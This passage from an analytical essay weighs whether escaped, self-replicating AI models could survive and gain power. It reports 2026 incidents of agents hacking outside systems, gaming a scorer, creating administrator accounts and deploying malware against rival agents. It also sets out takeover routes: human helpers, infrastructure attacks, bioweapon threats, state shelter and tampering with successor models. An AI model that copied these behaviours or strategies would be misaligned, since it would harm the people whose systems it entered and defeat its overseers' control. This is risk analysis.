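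Better methods could reduce the computing power needed. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. If a replicator could make a whole frontier run 52 times faster, 30,000 chips would finish it in under three weeks. But code that can run 52 times faster must have been badly tuned to begin with, so a replicator that started with good public training software would gain far less. Any trick it found would also be at least as useful to a company with 57 times as many chips.

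Research also takes judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. People at Anthropic fill that gap, but a replicator working alone could spend months on the wrong idea with nobody to correct it.

### The pace at the leading companies

An escaped model also has to keep up as newer models improve. Drawing on more than eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

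So if an Anthropic model escaped today and its weights never changed, after six months it would be behind by what used to be a year's progress. METR's range implies a lag of 8 to 18 months at the old pace.

The estimate has weaknesses. It may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

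METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. An escaped model would keep its research skills, but those alone may not produce the same gains. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, so the company's gains come from combining AI with researchers and a great many chips.

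Secrecy also protects developers' lead over escaped models, which can read published research but would have to steal anything unpublished. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

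Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. If AI did all the research, AI companies would gain little from their human researchers, but their advantage in chips would matter more. A replicator with 40 H100s would still have no realistic chance of keeping up. One with 30,000 might improve a good deal, but the companies would be running the same kind of automated research on far more hardware.

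### Switching to newer open weights

A replicator can improve without doing any research by downloading the best open-weight model available, giving it the old instructions and deleting its own former weights. Because other people do all the expensive work, this is the most serious problem for the claim that escaped models fall behind.

The best open-weight models are only slightly behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026, they have been an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability, a difference similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

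Open models are further behind closed models in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A model that keeps its original weights falls another month behind every month. A replicator that always switches to a new release within two months would stay roughly six to nine months behind, as long as those gaps held. That would keep it from becoming obsolete, though it wouldn't overtake the leading companies. The skeptics' argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a replicator would get ahead of everyone than to doubt that it could keep committing crimes competently.

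An escaped model's lag of several months behind the best model also matters less if its victims' security is years out of date. In the August debate, a security practitioner worried less about newly discovered flaws than about businesses still running Windows XP, and added that IT departments rarely use even the simple, existing scripts that would find their worst problems.

Well-maintained software is exposed for less time, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until the fix reaches users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. A small copy with a surplus of 74 cents an hour would take eight weeks to save that much, but 100 copies could raise it together in less than 14 hours and share the resulting attack.

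Hardware limits which newer models a replicator can adopt. GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight H200s even at one byte per parameter, so replicators on gaming cards or TV boxes would have to choose among much smaller models. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026, but the stronger GLM-5.3 is already available. Replicators on household hardware would therefore lag by more than the four-month average, though they too would improve with each new release.

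Replicators can improve this way only while somebody keeps publishing weights. If open-weight developers joined a worldwide slowdown, replicators would soon have the best public model. To improve further they would have to do their own training, which, judging by the table, would be very slow without tens of thousands of chips. If only the leading closed companies slowed down, open-weight developers would narrow the gap, and replicators would gain on the companies without doing any research. So the danger that replicators would undermine a slowdown depends more on which developers take part than on the replicators.

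### Whether a copy would accept a successor

Whether an escaped copy would replace its weights with a newer model's depends on where its goals come from, because doing so would end the old model at that location and start another.

If people launched the replicator with instructions to earn money and spread, most of its purpose is in the prompt, so a newer model it switches to can follow the same instructions. A model trained to refuse crime might not continue, but that seems a weak safeguard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, so a criminal replicator that switched to GLM-5.2 would probably keep working.

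A model that exfiltrated itself in pursuit of its own aims has more to lose by switching to a newer model, because those aims are in its weights. A newer model from a Chinese company would have no particular reason to share them. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, avoids even training itself further for this reason. The escaped model could fine-tune the newer one to share its aims, which the table suggests would take only hours of computing for a small model. But it would then have to check whether the training had worked or the newer model was only behaving as if it had. AI companies haven't solved this problem with their own models.

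An escaped model could also stay in charge and use the newer model as a subordinate. This would preserve its goals at first, but it would be supervising a stronger model, which would get harder with each upgrade. Or it could refuse to upgrade and fall behind.

In a large population, even a few copies that accepted successors could give rise to a line that outnumbers the rest. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 upgrades and that its descendants double every three days, while the others double every five. As long as free machines are plentiful, the upgraded line would match all the others combined in about 75 days. The original model's goals could disappear from most of the population even though 999 copies out of 1,000 had refused to give them up. This makes it harder for a misaligned model to carry out a long plan through many loosely connected copies. The upgraded copies would still be harmful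 if instructed to steal and spread.

### What natural selection would act on

Premise 5 of the evolutionary argument is that the copies best at hiding, earning and spreading will come to dominate. This requires copies to differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer successors because of them. In living things, copying errors supply many of the differences, but computers copy files exactly. Installation software can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the original's and fetch the file again if they don't match. A random error that did get through would most likely do nothing or damage the model, so useful variation would have to come from another source.

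| What could vary | How it would change | Would the next copy inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning, and almost never accident | Yes if the parent sends its own file, no if the new copy downloads the original |
| Notes and prompt | Any copy can edit them | Yes, including the mistakes |
| Harness | A copy rewrites part of its code | Yes, unless an integrity check rejects the change |
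| Choice of model | A copy installs a newer release | Yes |
| A lucky decision | The model's output varies from run to run | Only if the copy records what worked |

Digital Trends compares the inheritance of prompts, code and notes to the naturalist Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. The comparison is a good one because a copy can change its methods on purpose after seeing what failed, instead of waiting for a lucky accident. The traits that change fastest are therefore in text and code, where they affect what a copy does more than how capable it is.

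Goals could change in the same way. A copy could stop sending money to its owner because a line in its instructions changed, even if its weights stayed the same. The people who launch a replicator could protect those instructions with an integrity check, but a copy that can edit its own harness might remove the check. A model that wanted to preserve its goals, however, would probably check every new copy carefully.

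The speed of selection depends on how long a generation lasts. A variant that starts as one copy in 10,000 and leaves 10% more successors per generation than its rivals would need about 97 generations to make up half the population. If copies on household devices take five days per generation, that is 16 months, and several better open-weight models would probably come out in the meantime. Each hop between servers in Palisade's demonstration took about 50 minutes, according to TokenFeed. At that speed, 97 generations would take less than three and a half days, but only if the replicator kept finding servers with suitable chips.

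Selection would depend on how fast copies spread as well as how well they evade removal, since a copy that hides by doing nothing leaves no successors. Suppose two strains compete for the same machines. Without removals, a noisy strain would double every 3 days and a quiet one every 10, but the noisy strain loses copies at a rate of 0.18 a day and the quiet one at 0.03. At first, the noisy strain grows slightly faster, by about 5% a day against 4%. But it stops growing once copies occupy 22% of the machines, while the quiet strain can grow until they occupy 57%, so the quiet strain eventually drives the noisy one out. Selection therefore favors stealth in a crowded, long-lasting population, but it can favor speed early on or after a clean-up has freed many machines.

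People would also do much of the selecting. alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology, points out in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that tools from obsidian blades to telephones have "replicated" and evolved through the people who use them. Open-weight models do the same, as developers improve them for customers who want better programmers and assistants. A replicator that adopts one of these models benefits from that work, which can make it more capable much faster than competition among its own copies would. But selection by developers and customers doesn't favor a tendency toward self-preservation.

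Selection could also keep a population from catching up through research. Copies that devote their chips to a 2.6-year training run have none left for earning or spreading, so copies that skip the research outnumber them long before the research helps. One participant in the August debate argued more broadly that a swarm shaped by evolution follows local incentives and so can hardly carry out a coordinated long-term plan. Copies could still pool their chips if they all kept to one plan, but for the whole 2.6 years they would have to stop their own variants from defecting.

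## What models have done when they reached outside systems

Selection starts from whatever tendencies a model already has. Several incidents in 2026, in each of which a model got into computers its developer hadn't meant it to reach, give some idea of those tendencies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts don't describe any model copying its own weights, so these aren't cases of rogue replication, but they are the best evidence so far of what capable models try to get when nothing stops them.

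### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

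Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went to Hugging Face largely for clues about how to fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

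The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest hour. By its labels, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, few agents attacked mainly to gain wider access, though about two-thirds of the 100 showed some interest in it.

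The agents sought lasting access. On Hugging Face's servers they installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network, where staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained administrator access on July 19 with keys that earlier agents had left.

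The agents also took over some computing power. One agent broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, hoping to find a solution there. It found nothing helpful, but the agents kept the program as a base for reaching the internet and attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The agents used the program to run scripts and relay traffic, not to run copies of a model. OpenAI's account lists stolen login details, code and data, but no model weights. The outside investigators can't confirm this because their remit didn't cover the extent of the break-in.

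The agents didn't seem to value their own survival much. Those with little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their run or ruin their chance of passing. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. But several had already concluded that they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. Self-sacrifice can also help a group last, as when a honeybee dies defending the hive, so a population of replicators could be very persistent even if no copy minded being deleted.

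### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In each, a model working alone had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation |
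| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Stopped when it realized that the internet was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

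Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were reckless about the harm they might do. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the target was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

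This is Anthropic's judgment of its own models, and the company has already had to revise it once. In July it said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied too much on what they wrote about their beliefs. The finding that the models had no further goals has the same problem, though it also rests on what they did. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

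Other developers have had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models reached the internet during a test by the security company Irregular, again because of a mistake in the set-up. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). So the problem is not specific to one company's training. But the break-ins alone don't show whether the models sought lasting access or resources beyond their tasks.

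### Agents that fought over a shared machine

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which models used replication as a weapon. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different programming language. At first, no copy had information about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

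The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised malicious code as a rival's work, and deployed self-replicating malware that kept shutting down competing programs. They did this to finish a programming job, and nobody had told them to make anything that copied itself.

The fights often ended once the agents understood why they were fighting. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although it sometimes locked the other agents out first. In many truces, agents apologized, removed their malware and asked for a person to step in. Older models more often won by force or never resolved the conflict.

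Mythos 5 was very good at making peace, but it was also the most reckless model in Anthropic's recreations of its own incidents. In one of these, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. How a model treats its peers in a test is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat strangers' computers, so I wouldn't rely on any single test to predict how an escaped model would behave.

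### Finishing the task or collecting resources

The models in these cases may have taken resources only because doing so helped with their task, in which case the danger passes when the task ends. Or they may have learned a general tendency to acquire access, money and computing power, which would persist after any particular task.

Mythos 5's search for money is a good test of whether it wanted money for its own sake. It needed an email address to publish its package and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use login details for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Then it found a free email service and went on with the task. A model that wanted money for its own sake would have had reason to keep looking.

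Training offers a simple explanation for this behavior. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers reward models for solving problems very aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. OpenAI found that one of its research model's training runs had rewarded the model for probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and that this became more common as the run went on.

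METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was egregious, but its main purpose was still to pass a test.

Most of the evidence for a general tendency comes from the same attack. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began gathering access, login details and other things that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how hacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

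Alibaba's research agent ROME, which reportedly mined cryptocurrency, might be a purer example. *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's paper on ROME, describes training on software tasks with automatic tests, and cryptocurrency doesn't help code pass a test. If ROME began mining without being asked, it was collecting something its task didn't require. But its training data came from about a million public code repositories, which presumably included mining programs, and it may have run one without any plan for the proceeds. An attempt to spend the money would be much better evidence that it wanted resources. The reported mining is also no evidence that ROME copied its weights, since mining doesn't require that.

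I think the first reading fits most of these cases better. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because some tasks can't be finished. An agent with such a task can keep trying in case a little more access helps, as the July agents did for days. In practice, it may behave much like an agent that seeks resources for their own sake.

A model's instructions and software also make a large difference. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but someone who launched a replicator would choose different instructions.

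A model might also try to stay hidden inside its own company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to remove. One of the July investigators later worried that if agents' ambition and cooperation jumped by the same amount again, they could try hard to keep such a deployment going.

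### What a lasting population would want

If people launched the replicators, the copies would probably start with the goals in their instructions. An instruction to earn money and spread has no end point, so the copies would always have a use for more chips, accounts and login details, but much less use for political power. Someone could tell the copies to seize power, but the motive would then come from that person.

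Replicators might not follow their original instructions for long, however. The July agents adopted goals from one another without retraining. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A population of replicators that exchanged messages could change its goals in minutes, far faster than selection could change them.

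Defenders could exploit the same weakness by posting false orders to stop. The July agents had already run into impersonation, and at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote a message. At least one agent then seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

If only the copies that spread survived, caution would tend to disappear, because a copy that stops when it realizes it is harming strangers leaves fewer successors than one that carries on. Something similar happened in July without any copying. Some agents called the attack unethical and withdrew, which left the group to those that were willing. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board at the time, and more than 90% of them joined in.

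This kind of filtering would be slow if a model's restraint were partly due to chance. That may have been the case for the research model in Anthropic's incident, which stopped once but continued in most reruns with the same weights.

After enough filtering, the population would behave as if it wanted machines, income and freedom from removal, whatever its founders had intended. The agents in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged one another over a programming job because they thought their rivals were getting in the way. Defenders trying to delete the copies would be in the replicators' way too, so replicators could start attacking the people and systems that remove them, even if they never had power over people as a goal.

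## How a surviving population could turn resources into power

Replicators that fought back against removal could still lose. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks AIs wouldn't need superhuman abilities to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he considers only whether an AI attack could succeed, not why AIs would attack. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

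### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level model takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. With the same amount of computing, its developer could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow into the billions as they earn money for more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

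An escaped population would be far smaller than Karnofsky's 300 million copies. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it can run four of those copies, so 300 million would need 75 million H100s, more than twice the 32 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by mid-2026. The table applies the ratio of four copies per H100 to the resources a replicator might get.

| What the copies run on | H100s | Human-level copies | Compared with 300 million |
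|---|---|---|---|
| Two million hijacked TV boxes | 40 | 160 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Chips rented with all ransomware payments of 2024 | 31,500 | 126,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1% of the chips outside the five largest owners | 58,000 | 232,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1% of all AI chips sold by mid-2026 | 320,000 | 1.3 million | 1 in 230 |
| Chips rented with all losses reported to the FBI for 2024 | 642,000 | 2.6 million | 1 in 120 |

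Even the 1.7 million rogue copies in the Rogue Replication Timeline are fewer than 1% of Karnofsky's population.

A human-level model may need much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. One H100 can already run a small model on about 40 pieces of text at once, at 50 tokens a second each. If a model that size had human-level skills, every copy count in the table would be ten times higher. But companies and governments could also run ten times as many copies, so a replicator's share of the world's AI labor would still roughly equal its share of the chips.

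That share matters because other AIs would be working for the defenders. Karnofsky considers the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, and answers that this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere were willing to coordinate against people. His answer depends on the AIs people have put to work being willing to do so, and escaped copies can't make them willing just by surviving. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he is more hopeful about a world where only some AIs go rogue, because the side with 90% of the resources has usually won. Escaped copies with 1% of the chips would need most other AIs to join them.

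### Money and hired people

In an online debate about AIs only slightly smarter than people, one researcher asked what an escaped model would do once it had money. The researcher gave three reasons it might earn some. It could do business that AI companies avoid, such as crime. It could undercut those companies, whose prices have to cover training costs. And a misaligned model might work harder for itself than it had for its developer. But the researcher conceded that the model would presumably have much less money than a leading AI company, and that it would have no physical control over anything.

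Karnofsky suggests that escaped AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for what he calls an "AI headquarters", where the AIs could run without being switched off. People would own it on paper, and the authorities might see only a group of traders who rent a lot of computers. A replicator with $1 billion a year could pay 10,000 people $100,000 each if it spent nothing on chips. Another participant in the debate thought AIs could run companies the size of countries even without progress in robotics, because they could get people to do the physical work.

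Such an organization could lobby, fund political campaigns and hire good lawyers. But its property would be safe only as long as a government protected it, since courts could freeze its accounts and police could enter its buildings. It would also depend on outsiders to make anything. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's argument, points out that millions of brilliant desk workers can't turn a design or a new medicine into economic value without people to develop the product.

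Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AIs might be much better than people at running vast conspiracies because they don't have to recruit untrustworthy humans. A population without robots would need human helpers, so it would lose that advantage. If 100 helpers know who they are working for, and each has a 2% chance per year of telling the police, the chance that nobody talks is 13% after one year and 0.2% after three. The replicator could hide its identity from most of its helpers, but they might quit when they found out.

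A surviving population might do better with people who knew they were helping AIs and approved. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that an AI could befriend many people, complain that humans treat AIs unfairly and build a small political movement. Its supporters would then object when anyone tried to delete it. That could greatly lower the removal rate, and might even win replicators a legal right to exist. But tolerated replicators with money and sympathizers still wouldn't control humanity's future, and voters or courts could reverse their gains.

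### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

*Carl Shulman (Pt 2) (2023)*, an interview with a researcher who advised Karnofsky on his essay, discusses several ways AIs might take over, including using cyberattacks to seize physical infrastructure. This method suits replicators because any population living on hijacked machines must already be good at breaking into them. To coerce a government, though, the replicators would have to disable many important systems and keep them disabled.

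The historical record suggests that rogue AIs would find it difficult to gain power through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that such attacks have so far done very little harm, much less than physical attacks. Operators can usually restart the affected systems by hand within a few hours. If a water plant takes six hours to restart and attackers get back in ten days after each restart, the plant is down only 2.4% of the time. To keep it down half the time, they would have to break in again within six hours of every restart.

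A large population might manage that at some plants, since the record of past attacks comes from humans, who can't strike thousands of places at once. Operators might also run out of staff if every plant in a country failed in the same week. The harm could be enormous. Grey and Segerie list an attack that cripples a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure as an example of a catastrophic, but not existential, risk. A participant in the 2024 debate about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) imagined banks failing and people no longer trusting any connected computer, but didn't think this would lead to an overall loss of control unless robots were already widespread.

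Coercion also requires a promise that the attacks will stop if the victim gives in. A ransomware gang can make that promise because it controls its own software. A population of loosely connected copies may have no leader the others obey, so a government that gave in to one group could still be attacked by the rest. The copies also run on the electricity and networks they would be threatening, so a long blackout would shut many of them down.

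Hacking could give replicators control if the hacked machines could use force. Greenblatt describes a "sudden robot coup", in which rival countries build robot armies against each other and AIs take command of them. People might install off switches, but the switches would have to work remotely and resist tampering by the AIs, which he thinks is an awkward combination. Replicators could attempt such a coup only after people had built the armies, and the AIs already running those armies would be much better placed to carry it out.

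### Biological weapons

Planning a biological attack might take only a few copies, so this route depends much less on population size. Carrying out the attack would still require laboratory work and a means of spreading the pathogen, so a replicator without robots would have to hire or deceive people with the right skills. Some safety assessments assume that most attempts would fail because they require practical knowledge that people can't learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this assumption may create a false sense of security. Their warning is about people who use AI, but it also applies to a replicator with human helpers.

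An attack could kill a huge number of people without giving the replicator any power over the survivors. Karnofsky calls a bioweapon one of the worst strategies for an AI that wants to take over, unless the weapon is far more destructive than any known pandemic. He argues that using one would make everyone as angry and alert as possible, and the people still in charge of the chips could then shut the AI off. He adds that AIs won't always be rational and might cause havoc even when it is a bad idea. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an attack would bring control than to dismiss the risk of one.

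A replicator might gain more from threatening an attack than from carrying one out. The researcher who asked what comes after money suggested that an escaped AI could use such weapons to establish mutually assured destruction, a standoff in which neither side attacks because both would suffer terribly. Karnofsky likewise imagines a headquarters so dangerous that governments leave it alone, as they do many small countries.

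Such a threat would protect the AI but wouldn't let it govern anyone outside its base. The AI would gain time, which helps if its abilities are growing faster than its opponents' abilities, but an escaped population would more likely be falling behind. The threat would also have to come from one group that could carry it out and hold back when its demands were met. Defenders can weaken the threat in advance with measures such as stockpiling good masks and other protective equipment, which also help against natural pandemics.

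### Shelter from a state or a criminal group

A government could give replicators what they would find hardest to get for themselves: territory where the police are on their side, a reliable electricity supply and soldiers to guard their buildings. In return, the replicators could offer hacking, research or technology the country can't buy. Karnofsky, Shulman and the researcher in the online debate all mention some form of alliance with a state.

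Whether a government would want this deal depends on which model has escaped. If the replicator runs on open weights, the government can download the same file and run it on its own servers, without a partner with its own aims. The replicator could then offer only its stolen data and hijacked machines. A model that escaped from a leading company would be worth much more, especially to a country with no legal access to the best models. But the government could copy the weights, retrain the copy to obey and contain the original.

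A government that sheltered an escaped AI would control its power supply, so a successful alliance would at first strengthen the government, with the AI as its weapon or adviser. The AI could take control if officials came to rely on it for most decisions and lost the ability to check its advice. Even then, it would control only one country, and other governments could respond with sanctions, sabotage or war. The countries most likely to shelter an escaped AI are probably also those with the fewest advanced chips.

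A criminal group would be easier to recruit. It could launder money and open accounts, but it would have no territory to offer and would attract police attention of its own. Working with one would probably make the replicators more durable and more harmful, but no closer to taking control.

### Influence over AI companies and their next models

Karnofsky said in 2025 that people should worry most about an AI interfering with the training of other AIs. An AI that expects its company to replace it could try to make its successor resemble it, or at least cooperate with it. The successor would then have the customers' trust and the use of the company's chips without having to steal them. This could lead to lasting control, because people would keep giving the altered model more power as long as it seemed to work well.

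Greenblatt gives a similar account. Once AIs write most of a company's code, they could run a rogue deployment on the company's chips, hide it, and plant hidden loyalties in future models. The researcher in the online debate thought such an AI might also win over the company's other AIs, which by then would be doing most of the company's intellectual work. It might also take chips meant for experiments and use them to train a stronger model than the company had planned.

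All of this is much easier for an AI that never left the company. Escaped copies would have to break back in, bribe employees or contact copies still inside. Copies still inside might share the goals of a model that had escaped from the same company, but a replicator built on another developer's open weights would have no such allies. A population in the wild could contribute money, a place to receive stolen files and servers whose records the company can't see.

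Companies can make this harder by limiting how much data leaves their networks, keeping records of what their AIs do, and preventing any single model from controlling both a training run and the checks on it. Karnofsky notes that the AI might also have to solve the alignment problem its makers failed to solve if it wanted to give its successor particular goals, although making the successor somewhat more like itself could be easier.

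Karnofsky thinks a misaligned AI's best strategy is often to do nothing suspicious, be as helpful as possible and wait until people have put it in charge of almost everything. Escaping could ruin this plan, because if investigators found an escaped copy committing crimes, the company would have a strong reason to withdraw the same model from its own research. Greenblatt lists several reasons why an AI might act early anyway. It may expect other AIs with different goals to replace it, expect people to get better at detecting misalignment soon, or be impatient. Models that escape are therefore more likely to be ones that expect to run out of time.

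### Chips, electricity and repairs

Every population described so far depends on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and fix what breaks. In a January 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain power plants and buildings. To keep growing, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them and build new data centers.

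Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree most about robots. Cotra thinks the main limit on humanoid robots is their software, which AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also a problem, because human hands are extraordinarily sensitive and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth owning.

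Even if robot production grew rapidly, building a large robot workforce would take years. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra's shorter forecast also assumes that general-purpose robots become much more capable and that companies automate chip production because it is profitable. A rogue population would have to wait for companies to make these advances or secretly build its own industry.

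An AI might manage with some people's help long before it could do without people entirely. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but that it would need far more workers, perhaps tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs someone on site and so do countless other places. He also doubted that AIs would know everything they needed. If everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

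Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on that unwritten knowledge, and that more capable AIs will work out the rest by experiment. Lee's example still shows a serious problem for an escaped language model, which can use only what it learned in training and what it can find online.

An AI that depends on human industry could still run for some time without it. One participant in the online debate imagined a human-level AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, scavenging parts after everyone had died. Another objected that people underestimate how much industry depends on fragile supply chains. Electricity may be easier to replace than those supply chains. An H100 in a data center uses about 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. If a 400-watt solar panel averages a fifth of its maximum output, 14 panels can supply one chip, and a small solar farm can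 supply a thousand. If 5% of the chips failed each year, half would still work after 13 years. The AI would have that long to learn to make new ones, with whatever robots it had at the start.

Another RAND study supports the view that surviving without people would be hard for an AI. Vermeer, who led the study, describes its findings in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

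The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads. It considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, although a secret industrial effort to release much stronger greenhouse gases could.

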